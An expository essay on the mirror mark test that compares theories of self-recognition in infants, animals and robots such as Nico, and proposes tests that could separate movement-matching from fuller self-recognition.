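The evidence for the first level includes an experiment, described by Rochat and Striano, with newborns less than a day old. Newborns tend to turn towards a touch at the corner of the mouth, with their mouths open. They did this almost three times as often when an experimenter stroked their cheek as when their own hand happened to touch it. Rochat and Striano infer an early sense of the body. A lean theorist can reply that the newborns were only responding to a difference in sensation, since they feel an experimenter's touch on the cheek alone but feel their own touch on both the cheek and the hand.

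Rochat and Striano suggest showing infants a series of different events that all match their own movements, until they lose interest, and then showing them an event that matches but doesn't involve their movements. If the infants' interest revived, they would apparently be grouping the earlier events as things they had done themselves. That would be better evidence of a self than distinguishing one pair of displays, though it might still show only that infants have a category for things that move with them.

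In *The Uncanny Mirror* (2011), Rochat and the philosopher Dan Zahavi question the usual interpretation of passing the mark test. They argue that children are self-aware before they pass, because every experience involves some minimal awareness of oneself as the one having it. A child already knows her face by feel, from frowning, chewing and being kissed, and the mirror shows her how it looks to other people. Rochat and Zahavi think this can be unsettling as well as useful, which may be why some toddlers hide or look away.

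Their account readily explains embarrassment, but it attributes more to the child than the mark test measures. A child could learn that the face in the mirror is hers and has rouge on it without thinking about how anyone else sees her. The more defensible claim is that passing requires a child to connect two ways of knowing the same body.

Boyle describes this connection more exactly. Someone who feels her arm move cannot sensibly wonder whose arm it is, but she can if she sees an arm move in a video of a crowd. Philosophers say that the judgement based on feeling is immune to error through misidentification, because it does not depend on picking someone out and deciding that this person is oneself. Boyle thinks that most animals have simple first-person thoughts that are immune to this error, such as those that come with hunger or movement.

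Mirror self-recognition requires the thought "that's me". Boyle compares it with a story in which Winnie the Pooh follows tracks in the snow until he learns that he made them himself by walking in circles. He knew that he was walking and that something had left tracks, but had not realised that he was the one who had left them. Boyle calls the ability to make this connection "objective self-awareness". It involves thinking of oneself as an object in the world, but not necessarily as an object with a mind.

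Boyle's reading, that the child thinks "that's me", is more plausible than Gallup's because it credits the child with only what the task seems to need. Heyes would object that even this thought is unnecessary if the child can simply use the information in the image. Boyle's reply relies on monkeys, which use mirrors skilfully but apparently do not recognise themselves, so her case depends on whether monkeys really lack self-recognition.

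### Pigeons that learned to peck a hidden dot

In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner tried to produce mark-test behaviour in pigeons. They rewarded the birds for pecking at blue dots on their own bodies and separately taught them to use a mirror to find dots on a wall. In the test, a bib kept each pigeon from directly seeing a dot on its breast. With a mirror in front of it, the bird pecked towards the dot. Nautilus quotes the conclusion that "we should not attribute this" to self-awareness or a self-concept.

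According to Nautilus, Gallup replied that an animal should spontaneously use the mirror to explore its body before anyone marks it, which the pigeons had not done. This requirement reasonably distinguishes them from his chimpanzees, which looked into their own mouths without any reward. But with this reply Gallup concedes that touching the mark is not enough, and that the evidence for self-recognition comes partly from what the animal does beforehand.

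The pigeons trained to pass the mark test show that an observer cannot infer a self-concept from a touch alone, and that the history behind the touch matters. They don't show that children pass in the same way, just as one student memorising an answer doesn't show that another didn't work it out. Toddlers, unlike the pigeons, receive no food for touching dots. They do spend many months with adults who point at the mirror, say their names and wipe their faces, and nobody has a full record of what they learn from this.

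### Macaques that inspect themselves

Chang and colleagues (2015) trained macaques to associate a spot of light seen on the face in a mirror with an irritation felt at the same place. Boyle reports that after extensive training the macaques passed the mark test and showed some self-directed behaviour. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, criticise attempts to "engineer" self-recognition in primates. Boyle says they regard the macaques' behaviour as a mere simulation of self-recognition.

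Gallup's reply to the pigeon study works less well here, because the macaques also directed behaviour at themselves. It is fair to call the result a simulation if the animals only repeated what they had learned. If they used the mirror to inspect body parts that their training had not involved, it would be hard to say how the simulation differs from the real ability. Chinn and colleagues likewise combined touch with a mirror to train toddlers, who passed earlier as a result, but nobody calls their success a simulation. The important difference is that toddlers eventually pass without training, while macaques normally do not.

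Some macaques may recognise themselves without any such training. In *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) noticed that two monkeys with surgical head implants looked into mirrors while grooming around the implant, though both failed the mark test. The researchers then filmed five implanted monkeys with mirrors and with the same mirrors covered in black plastic. The monkeys touched the implant area or their genitals nearly ten times as often with a small mirror as without one. Some also held the mirror at a suitable angle.

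The ratio is less exact than it sounds because the monkeys made very few such touches without a mirror. But they also adjusted the mirror or their bodies to get a better view. De Veer and van den Bos (1999), in *A critical review of methodology and interpretation of mirror self-recognition research*, accept this kind of self-exploration as evidence of self-recognition. Rajala and colleagues suggest that a monkey cares too little about a dab of dye to touch it, but cares enough about a large implant. If so, monkeys fail the dye test because they lack motivation, much like a toddler who doesn't mind the rouge.

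Boyle's main argument against the lean theories is that monkeys have the abilities those theories require and still do not recognise themselves. If Rajala and colleagues are right that monkeys do recognise themselves, this argument fails, and those abilities might be enough. Rajala and colleagues favour a lean explanation, in which an animal learns the contingency between its own movements and the reflection. But infants detect this kind of match by five months and do not pass the mark test for another year, so contingency learning cannot be the whole explanation for children.

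### Brain connections in toddlers who pass

Bulgarelli and colleagues looked for evidence of self-awareness in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when adults rest and when they think about themselves. In adults, the network seems to be more involved in thinking about one's psychological characteristics than in recognising one's body. Bulgarelli and colleagues reasoned that if passing the mark test reflects only body recognition, an understanding of mirrors or a willingness to touch the mark, it should be largely unrelated to this network.

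Researchers gave 18-month-olds the mark test, then fitted them with a cap that shines near-infrared light into the head and measures changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The toddlers sat on a parent's lap and watched coloured bubbles. The researchers counted two regions as connected if their oxygen levels tended to rise and fall together. Fifty-two toddlers provided no usable recording, for example because they refused the cap or moved too much. The researchers compared 18 toddlers who passed the mark test with 22 who failed.

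Toddlers who passed had stronger connections between the front of the brain and two regions towards the back on the right side. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .04 and p = .001). These results are based on the signal from blood carrying oxygen. The signal from blood without oxygen, which usually provides a check, did not differ significantly between the groups in the same analysis.

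The toddlers who passed also had stronger connections elsewhere, so they may simply have had more mature brains. One way to check this is to compare the number of stronger connections with the number expected by chance. The cap had 30 measuring points, giving up to 72 pairs that linked the front of the brain with the regions of interest and up to 363 other pairs. By chance, about 2.5 per cent of pairs should appear significantly stronger in the group that passed, or roughly 2 of the 72 and 9 of the 363, but the actual numbers were 8 and 13. Most of the excess was therefore in the network, although this is only a rough guide because the pairs are not independent. The formal test for such a pattern was not significant across both halves of the brain (p = .085), but a separate test of the right half was (p = .008).

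The result is some evidence against the idea that children who pass are only more willing to touch their faces. It is weaker evidence for a self-concept, because the same network is active when adults remember, plan and think about other people. A toddler with stronger connections in it might have a better memory for her own appearance or hold two representations in mind more easily. Bulgarelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the connections help children pass. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same children from an earlier age.

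### The months between matching and passing

Heyes suggested that monkeys might fail the mark test because they do not notice the contingency between their movements and the reflection. Mitchell objected that five-month-olds notice this contingency and still fail. Heyes replied that monkeys and infants might fail for different reasons. Her reply is logically sound, but it leaves open why the infants fail.

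Each theory requires something that develops between about five and 18 months of age. Gallup, Heyes and Boyle wrote mainly about apes and monkeys, so their rows in the table extend their arguments to infants.

| Theory | What a five-month-old already has | What arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Sensory awareness of its own body | A self-concept, formed partly through social experience |
| Lewis | A perceptual self | The idea of "me" |
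| Perner, Suddendorf | A model of its present surroundings | A second representation to compare with the first |
| Heyes | A distinction between its body and the rest of the world | Skill in using feedback from an unusual place |
| Mitchell, inductive | A match between felt and seen leg movements | A match that covers the whole body and face, an understanding of mirrors, or both |
| Mitchell, deductive | Sight of its own hands | A full understanding of hidden objects and of body parts as separate things |
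| Loveland | The ability to notice that the image moves with it | Knowledge of what mirrors are useful for |
| Rochat | Differentiation and situation | Identification |
| Rochat and Zahavi | Experience of its body from within | An experience of itself as seen from outside |
| Boyle | First-person thoughts that require no identification | The thought "that's me" |

Every theory in the table is consistent with the gap, so the gap alone does not favour any of them. A two-year-old can do hundreds of things that a five-month-old can't. To explain the gap, a theorist has to show that the proposed ability usually appears shortly before a child passes the mark test, and that children without the ability fail because they lack it.

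The theories of Perner and Suddendorf and Mitchell's deductive theory are the easiest to test, because researchers can measure pretend play or the search for hidden objects without a mirror. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that children fully understand hidden objects at about 18 to 24 months, which fits the deductive theory well. Identification and "that's me" are harder to measure separately from the mirror test. Explanations based on them describe convincingly what the child has achieved, but not why she achieves it at 18 months instead of 10 months.

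Practice with vibrating discs helps infants pass the mark test, which suggests that difficulty finding the right place on the skin accounts for some of the delay. None of the rich theories predicts this, but all of them are compatible with it as a separate obstacle. Children's difficulty with delayed video fits Rochat's sequence, in which permanence follows identification, but it also fits any theory in which younger children still rely partly on contingency.

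Researchers could learn more by giving the same children the mark test every two weeks from about 12 months, along with tests of pretend play, finding hidden objects, using a mirror to find a toy and reaching for the spot where their face was touched. They would need a control group that took the mark test less often, since practice improves performance. If many children passed without one of these abilities, lacking it could not be what had held them back. If many children passed within a few weeks of gaining a particular ability, researchers could try teaching it to others and see whether they passed sooner.

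## Does the infant gap limit what robots have shown?

Someone who doubts that robots recognise themselves could turn the gap between the two infant abilities into an argument:

1. Infants detect visual-proprioceptive contingency by about five months.
2. Most of them fail the mark test for about another year.
3. So detecting contingency is not enough for an infant to pass.
4. A contingency-only robot's success at a mirror consists in detecting contingency.
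5. So its success is evidence only of the ability that infants have at five months.

This argument combines points that several people have made separately. Mitchell used the first three steps against Heyes in a dispute about why monkeys fail the mirror test. Stoytchev comes closest to the last two. He thinks it plausible that self-recognition begins with a stage of self-detection based on timing, and he claims only self-detection for his robot. Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, in *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies* (2016), also define self-detection as a process that comes before "the conscious act of self-recognition". Anderson and Gallup (2011) make a related point about animals, including fish whose brains respond differently to a mirror image and to a live fish: "simple discrimination clearly does not equate to self-recognition".

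The conclusion seems roughly right, but mostly because of step 4. The infant evidence supports it less than its place at the top of the list suggests.

### Do the same infants detect the match and fail the test?

Step 3 requires infants who both detect contingency and fail the mark test. The leg videos show that infants detect it as a group, and individual preferences are too unstable to identify which infants do. Still, a rough estimate is possible. Of the 60 five-month-olds in Bahrick and Watson's first three experiments, 51 looked longer at the recording. Suppose that every infant who noticed the difference preferred the recording, and that the others favoured one screen by chance. If *d* is the share who noticed,

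d + (1 − d)/2 = 51/60

which makes *d* 0.7. The share would be higher if some infants noticed the difference but preferred the live picture. With only 60 infants, it could also be as low as about a half. Since hardly any child passes the mark test before 15 months, nearly all the infants who noticed would have failed it.

Stoytchev also cites a 2001 experiment in which Flom and Bahrick found that five-month-olds could tell their own leg movements from another infant's when both appeared only as dots.

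A bigger problem is that an infant who detects the match in a video of its legs might miss it in a mirror. If so, its failure on the mark test would not show that passing takes more than detecting contingency. Twelve-month-olds provide better evidence. Most of them repeat actions at a mirror while watching the image closely, so they have probably noticed the match there, yet most of them leave the mark alone.

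Step 1 also leaves open how infants interpret the match. On the view that Bahrick and Watson connect with Eleanor Gibson, detecting the match already amounts to perceiving oneself. By step 5, the robot would then have shown evidence of a basic kind of self-perception, unless the sceptic could explain why the same match means less in a robot.

### How much of the year counts

An infant who cannot reach accurately for its own face will fail the mark test even if it recognizes itself in the mirror. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, describe a study of infants who had vibrating buzzers on different parts of their bodies. At three to four months, the infants moved their whole bodies in response. Movements of the correct limb towards the buzzer developed between about four and twelve months. Failing the mark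 test during most of the first year is therefore very weak evidence that an infant does not recognize itself.

The months from about 12 to 18 are more informative, because by then most children can reach for a spot where their face is touched. Even in these months, some children who recognise themselves fail the test. The usual age of passing also varies. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* reports that a 2004 study challenged the belief that nearly all children pass by 24 months. CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection* states that infants who have more face-to-face contingent interaction with their parents recognise themselves earlier.

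The part of the gap that supports step 3 is therefore closer to six months than to a year. If the mark test typically missed three months of recognition, children would spend only about three months able to reach for their faces and notice the match without recognising themselves. Nobody knows the true figure. A short gap would be enough to show that children can notice the match before they recognise themselves, but it would be a poor measure of how far a robot has to go.

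### What are the infants missing?

Detecting contingency might also be enough for self-recognition even if it is not enough to pass the mirror test, because passing requires a child to recognise the image and then act on it. If 14-month-olds recognise themselves but cannot find the spot on their own skin, Nico would be closer to a toddler than the sceptic allows. The gap's implications for robots depend on which abilities infants develop between detecting contingency and passing the test.

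| What 14-month-olds might lack | Would they recognise their image? | What would follow for a contingency-only robot |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in finding the marked place on their skin | Possibly | It might only need to learn to reach |
| A wish to touch the mark | Possibly | It might only need a reason to reach |
| Knowledge of how their face normally looks | Possibly, by its movement | It could not notice a mark until it learned its own appearance |
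| An understanding that the image shows their own body | No | Matching would fall short of recognition |
| A self-concept | No, on Gallup's account | Matching would fall short, and the missing part might be hard to build |

The training with vibrating discs suggests that poor localisation accounts for part of the gap, and the behaviour of the Munich children who wiped their faces only on request suggests that a lack of motivation accounts for another part. Infants are less likely to fail because they don't know their own faces, since most can tell their face from another baby's by eight months. But a child might recognise her features without remembering them well enough to notice a spot.

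CARTA mentions a strong correlation between self-awareness tasks and tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. That would fit Mitchell's deductive theory, which requires children to have a better representation of their bodies. But older or more mature children could do better on both kinds of task for unrelated reasons.

Gold and Scassellati also think Nico lacks something besides the ability to reach and knowledge of its own appearance. They suggest that the hardest part to reproduce is probably people's understanding that a mirror image is an illusion or a representation of themselves. They add that it is unclear how far any other species understands this. They largely agree with the sceptic about what Nico lacks, but they still call what it does self-recognition.

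### Which robots does step 4 describe?

Step 4 is true of Nico's 2007 program, Stoytchev's arm and TIAGo. TIAGo compared place and direction as well as timing, but it was still matching its movements to what it saw.

Other designs add a different kind of information. Of the seven earlier systems in Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng's comparison, four used only vision and motor commands, two combined vision with proprioception, and the seventh also used touch. Their own robot had artificial skin that registered acceleration, pressure and nearby objects. It first looked for parts of the image that moved when it sensed its arm moving. It then used touch to look for "usable" objects, which were those that moved when the arm moved and touched them.

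That extra step matters because a toy moves when the arm pushes it, so a robot using timing alone may group the two together. A robot that also registers the contact has a way to tell its arm from an object the arm is moving. It could perhaps treat a reflection differently too, since the reflected arm moves without any contact where it appears. But the researchers were studying objects and did not give the robot a mark test.

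The argument limits only one design, because step 4 does not apply to robots that identify themselves by other means. Physics Today described the later version of Nico as recognising its arm by appearance, and Nao's program assumed that the face in the mirror was Nao's. A sceptic needs a different argument for such robots.

Robots that use language models are harder to place. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* tests Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in a mobile robot and refers to Rochat's five levels of self-awareness. It gives mirror contingency as an example of the second level, situation, and puts recognition of one's mirror image at the third, identification. On that scale, a robot that detects only contingency is one level below recognising itself.

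But the same work uses "self-identification" for a different ability, working out what type of entity one is. A model might correctly conclude that it is a mobile robot without knowing which of two mobile robots in a mirror it controls.

### What the robot's success is evidence of

A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result | more than matching) ÷ P(result | matching only)

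Suppose a robot with a rich representation of itself would pick out its mirror image in 95 per cent of trials, and a robot that only detects contingency would do just as well. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a success doesn't change the odds that a robot has the richer representation. If the richer robot passed a harder test 80 per cent of the time and the contingency-only robot 5 per cent of the time, one pass would multiply those odds by 16.

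This reasoning doesn't involve infants. Step 5 follows almost directly from step 4, because if matching is enough to produce a result, the result gives no reason to infer anything beyond matching. With Nico there is even less to infer, since anyone can read the formula.

In adults, picking out one's own reflection goes together with knowing whose face it is and being able to find a crumb on it. Infants still give us reason not to assume that a robot with the first ability has the others, or nearly has them. One-year-olds apparently notice that the image moves with them, yet do not use it to find a mark on themselves.

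One might also object to the word "only" in step 5. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the primatologist Frans de Waal argues against treating self-awareness as something that a species either has or lacks. If it comes in degrees, as he holds, detecting contingency might be a modest form of self-recognition. Lanillos and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that the mirror test can be "partially passed" without self-consciousness. They turn the question "Is this my body?" into whether the robot is generating these effects, which it can answer from prediction errors.

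A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yale creates first self aware robot* proposed a more demanding middle position. The robot would have to identify its reflection by movement and then detect visual changes in itself. The commenter thought such a robot would have a meaningful self-model, even without emotions or a model of its place among other people.

It is reasonable to give a robot partial credit as long as we specify what it achieved. Nico met the commenter's first condition but not the second. If we say only that it "recognises itself", readers will probably assume it met both.

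### Is such a robot like a five-month-old?

In some ways Nico did much less than a five-month-old, so stating its ability as an age makes it sound more like an infant than it was. Its program registered only whether an object was moving, whereas infants notice the direction of a leg's movement as early as three months. Infants also choose what to watch and get bored. Nico showed no interest in anything and moved its arm every five seconds because it was programmed to. A one-year-old who waves at a mirror, stops and waves again seems to be checking something. Nico's random movements provided equally good data, but it did not make them in order to check anything.

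In other ways, Nico did more than the infants, because it learned a category from its own arm and then applied it to a reflection it had never seen. Gold and Scassellati describe the arm and its reflection as two instances of the category "self". The infants in the leg experiments looked longer at one display, but their behaviour does not show that they put the legs on the screen and the legs under the bib into one category.

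How much this counts in Nico's favour depends on how the robot uses the label. During the mirror test, Nico kept moving at random whatever the program concluded, so it would have behaved the same way if the programmers had called the category "group 2" instead of "self". The name added nothing to what Nico did achieve, which was to generalise from its arm to its reflection.

Stoytchev describes a practical use for such a label. He says that a robot can detect its image on a television and use the image to guide its hand to an object that it can see only on the screen. With a wrong label, the robot would watch the wrong arm and miss the object. This task still differs from finding a mark on one's own body.

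Robots also don't have to acquire abilities in the order children do. Nao could reach for marks on its face without ever having identified its image by movement. An engineer may find it easier to leave out an ability that children develop early than one they develop later. Listing the tasks a robot can do is clearer than giving it a developmental age.

### Gold and Scassellati's opposite inference

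Gold and Scassellati use Nico to argue in the other direction. They distinguish two kinds of theory about how children and animals come to recognise their reflections. In social theories, the subject must have some idea of how it appears to others, while in matching theories, comparing felt and seen movement is enough. Children begin to recognise themselves within a few months of showing sympathy for others in distress, which some researchers take as a sign that the two abilities are linked. Gold and Scassellati reply that comparing ages and species cannot by itself show whether the link is more than a coincidence.

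A single machine that recognised itself in a mirror without social understanding would refute the claim that such understanding is necessary. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) accepts that the Yale robots challenge social theories in this way, because they rely on purely statistical matching. But it calls their self-recognition reminiscent of "a rather incomplete model" of the self-awareness found in infants.

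The inference is sound if the robot really does what the theory is about. It holds for the task of picking out one's own image by its movement, so a social theorist can no longer point to this task alone as proof of social understanding. The inference fails for the mark test because Nico never took it.

Nico arguably had a little social understanding, because its program bases its model of other people on the robot itself, which is faintly like a child using her own experience to understand someone else. But Stoytchev's robot picked out most of its image on a television without any model of other agents. Nico also used its model of itself to model others, while the social theories require an understanding of others to be used to understand oneself.

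Gold and Scassellati go further when they suggest that the mirror test "may merely be a test" of how well an organism adapts to new visual feedback. Nico is weaker evidence for this claim. They argue that the parts of the test Nico left out should not be very hard, since a robot could learn its appearance from the image regions already labelled "self", and even trained pigeons can use a mirror to find dots on their bodies. The plan is plausible, and Nao later carried out parts of it. But a plan is not a counterexample, and the comparison with trained pigeons does little to show that a robot has recognised itself.

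### What is enough for a machine and what explains a child

A pocket calculator multiplies without having memorised the times tables. It proves that multiplication does not require memorised tables, but a teacher who wants to know how her pupils multiply will learn nothing from it. The same difference separates two claims about robots:

- **Sufficiency:** this procedure, in this body and this room, is enough to produce the behaviour.
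- **Explanation:** children use this procedure, and changes in it account for when they begin to succeed.

Nico shows that its method is sufficient to pick out a moving image. In 2015, Anderson and Gallup objected to treating this kind of result as an explanation of self-recognition. In a passage that Lanillos and colleagues quote, they say that simulating features of self-recognition does not make the mechanisms "the same, similar, or even remotely related". Lanillos and colleagues agree that, because the experiments are simplified, it is debatable whether robots recognise themselves in the way chimpanzees do.

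The objection also counts against the sceptic. If a robot's mechanism may have nothing to do with a child's, then contingency detection might be enough for a robot even if it is not enough for infants. An engineer could add a reaching system to a contingency detector and obtain a robot that touches marks at a mirror, regardless of what 12-month-olds do. Step 3 can therefore show only that detecting contingency does not guarantee the rest of mirror self-recognition, and it cannot set a limit on what machines could do with contingency.

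To show that a procedure that works in a robot also explains what children do, researchers would need to find the same pattern of errors in both. Nico's simple version fails this comparison because it ignores direction. A timing cue may still be part of the explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which Bigelow showed children films of photographs of themselves or other infants, with the photographs moving either in or out of time with the child. They take it as evidence that children use timing to recognise themselves. Nico's program would also classify a photograph as the robot itself if the photograph moved in time with the robot's motors.

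The delay in infants also needs explaining. Gold and Scassellati suggest that some species may fail the mirror test because their development is too short for them to learn a model of their own movements that is both detailed and flexible. The time needed to learn such a model might also explain why infants take a while to make sense of a mirror at all, but not why one-year-olds who already play with their reflections ignore the mark for months, since by then they seem to cope with the image's odd location.

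Even the step from matching to agency is disputed. According to a popular account, people know they caused something because what they sense matches what they predicted. Lanillos and colleagues mention critics who think this match is not enough, and that the mind must also detect contingency and infer a cause. Their program therefore combines prediction error with a separate judgement about contingency. If the critics are right, an infant could predict how its legs will look without concluding that it is moving them, let alone that the image shows its own body.

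### Tests that could separate the readings

An ordinary mirror is a poor test for comparing explanations because so many mechanisms pass it. Suppose three robots can all reach any place on their own faces, and reach for the marked spot whenever they see a mark on something they treat as themselves. The timing robot treats anything that moves with its motors as itself, while the face robot does so with anything that looks like it. The combined robot learned its appearance from an image that moved as it did, remembers that appearance, and tracks whether an image is live.

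| Display, with a mark on the face | Timing robot | Face robot | Combined robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Reaches | Reaches | Reaches |
| Recording of itself from an earlier session | Does not reach | Reaches | Knows the face but need not reach |
| Live image two seconds late | Does not reach | Reaches | Reaches once it has learned the lag |
| Robot of another colour that copies it in perfect time | Reaches | Does not reach | Depends on which cue it trusts more |
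| Still photograph of itself | Does not reach | Reaches | Knows the face but need not reach |

The recording should come from a session with the same schedule of movements, as in Bahrick and Watson's yoked design, so that the robot cannot distinguish it from a live image by the amount of motion. The robot also needs a second way to respond besides reaching, such as naming whose face it sees. Otherwise, a robot that recognises its own face but infers that the mark is old would behave just like one that recognises nothing.

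A perfect mimic is useful only if it looks different from the robot. An imperfect mimic is more informative because researchers could gradually increase its lag and record when the robot stops classifying the mimic as itself. They could then look for a similar limit in infants.

The other tests concern the mark:

- **An untrained mark.** The mark should differ in kind and position from anything in training. Skinner's pigeons, which Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness* describes as "technically passing", had trained with the same blue dots. A strip of yellow tape would have been harder to explain by training. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that rewards can teach a subject to touch the right place without recognising the image or noticing anything odd about the face.
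- **A sham mark.** Someone presses the robot's face in the same way but leaves nothing visible. If a robot with touch-sensitive skin reaches as often as before, it is responding to the touch. A useful variant would be a dot on the glass, which covers part of the reflected face but stays put when the face moves.
- **Transfer to video.** After the mirror, the robot sees its marked face live on a screen, filmed from a new angle. A robot that has merely learned which arm posture goes with which place in the mirror picture should miss. Failure would be ambiguous, though, since young children also do worse with live video than with a mirror.

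These tests can show how a robot uses an image, but not whether it experiences anything. Georgie and colleagues leave open how to measure subjective experience in a robot, and tests without a mirror have the same problem. Georgie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved one robot arm with their left hand while a second robot touched their right. The longer the delay between the movement and the touch, the more ticklish the touch felt. An engineer could easily program a robot to turn down its touch signal when there is no delay, but nobody would take that as evidence that the robot had felt ticklish before.

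Infants between 12 and 18 months should see the same displays, with additions that Hoffmann and colleagues suggest. Experimenters could ask the child to touch her nose, put a buzzing target on her face both at the mirror and away from it, or use a mirror that distorts the image. If a 14-month-old touches her nose on request and reaches for the buzzing target, but ignores a spot of rouge in the same place, the problem is not her ability to reach it. If she then wipes the rouge off after cleaning a doll, she probably already knew that the nose in the mirror was hers.
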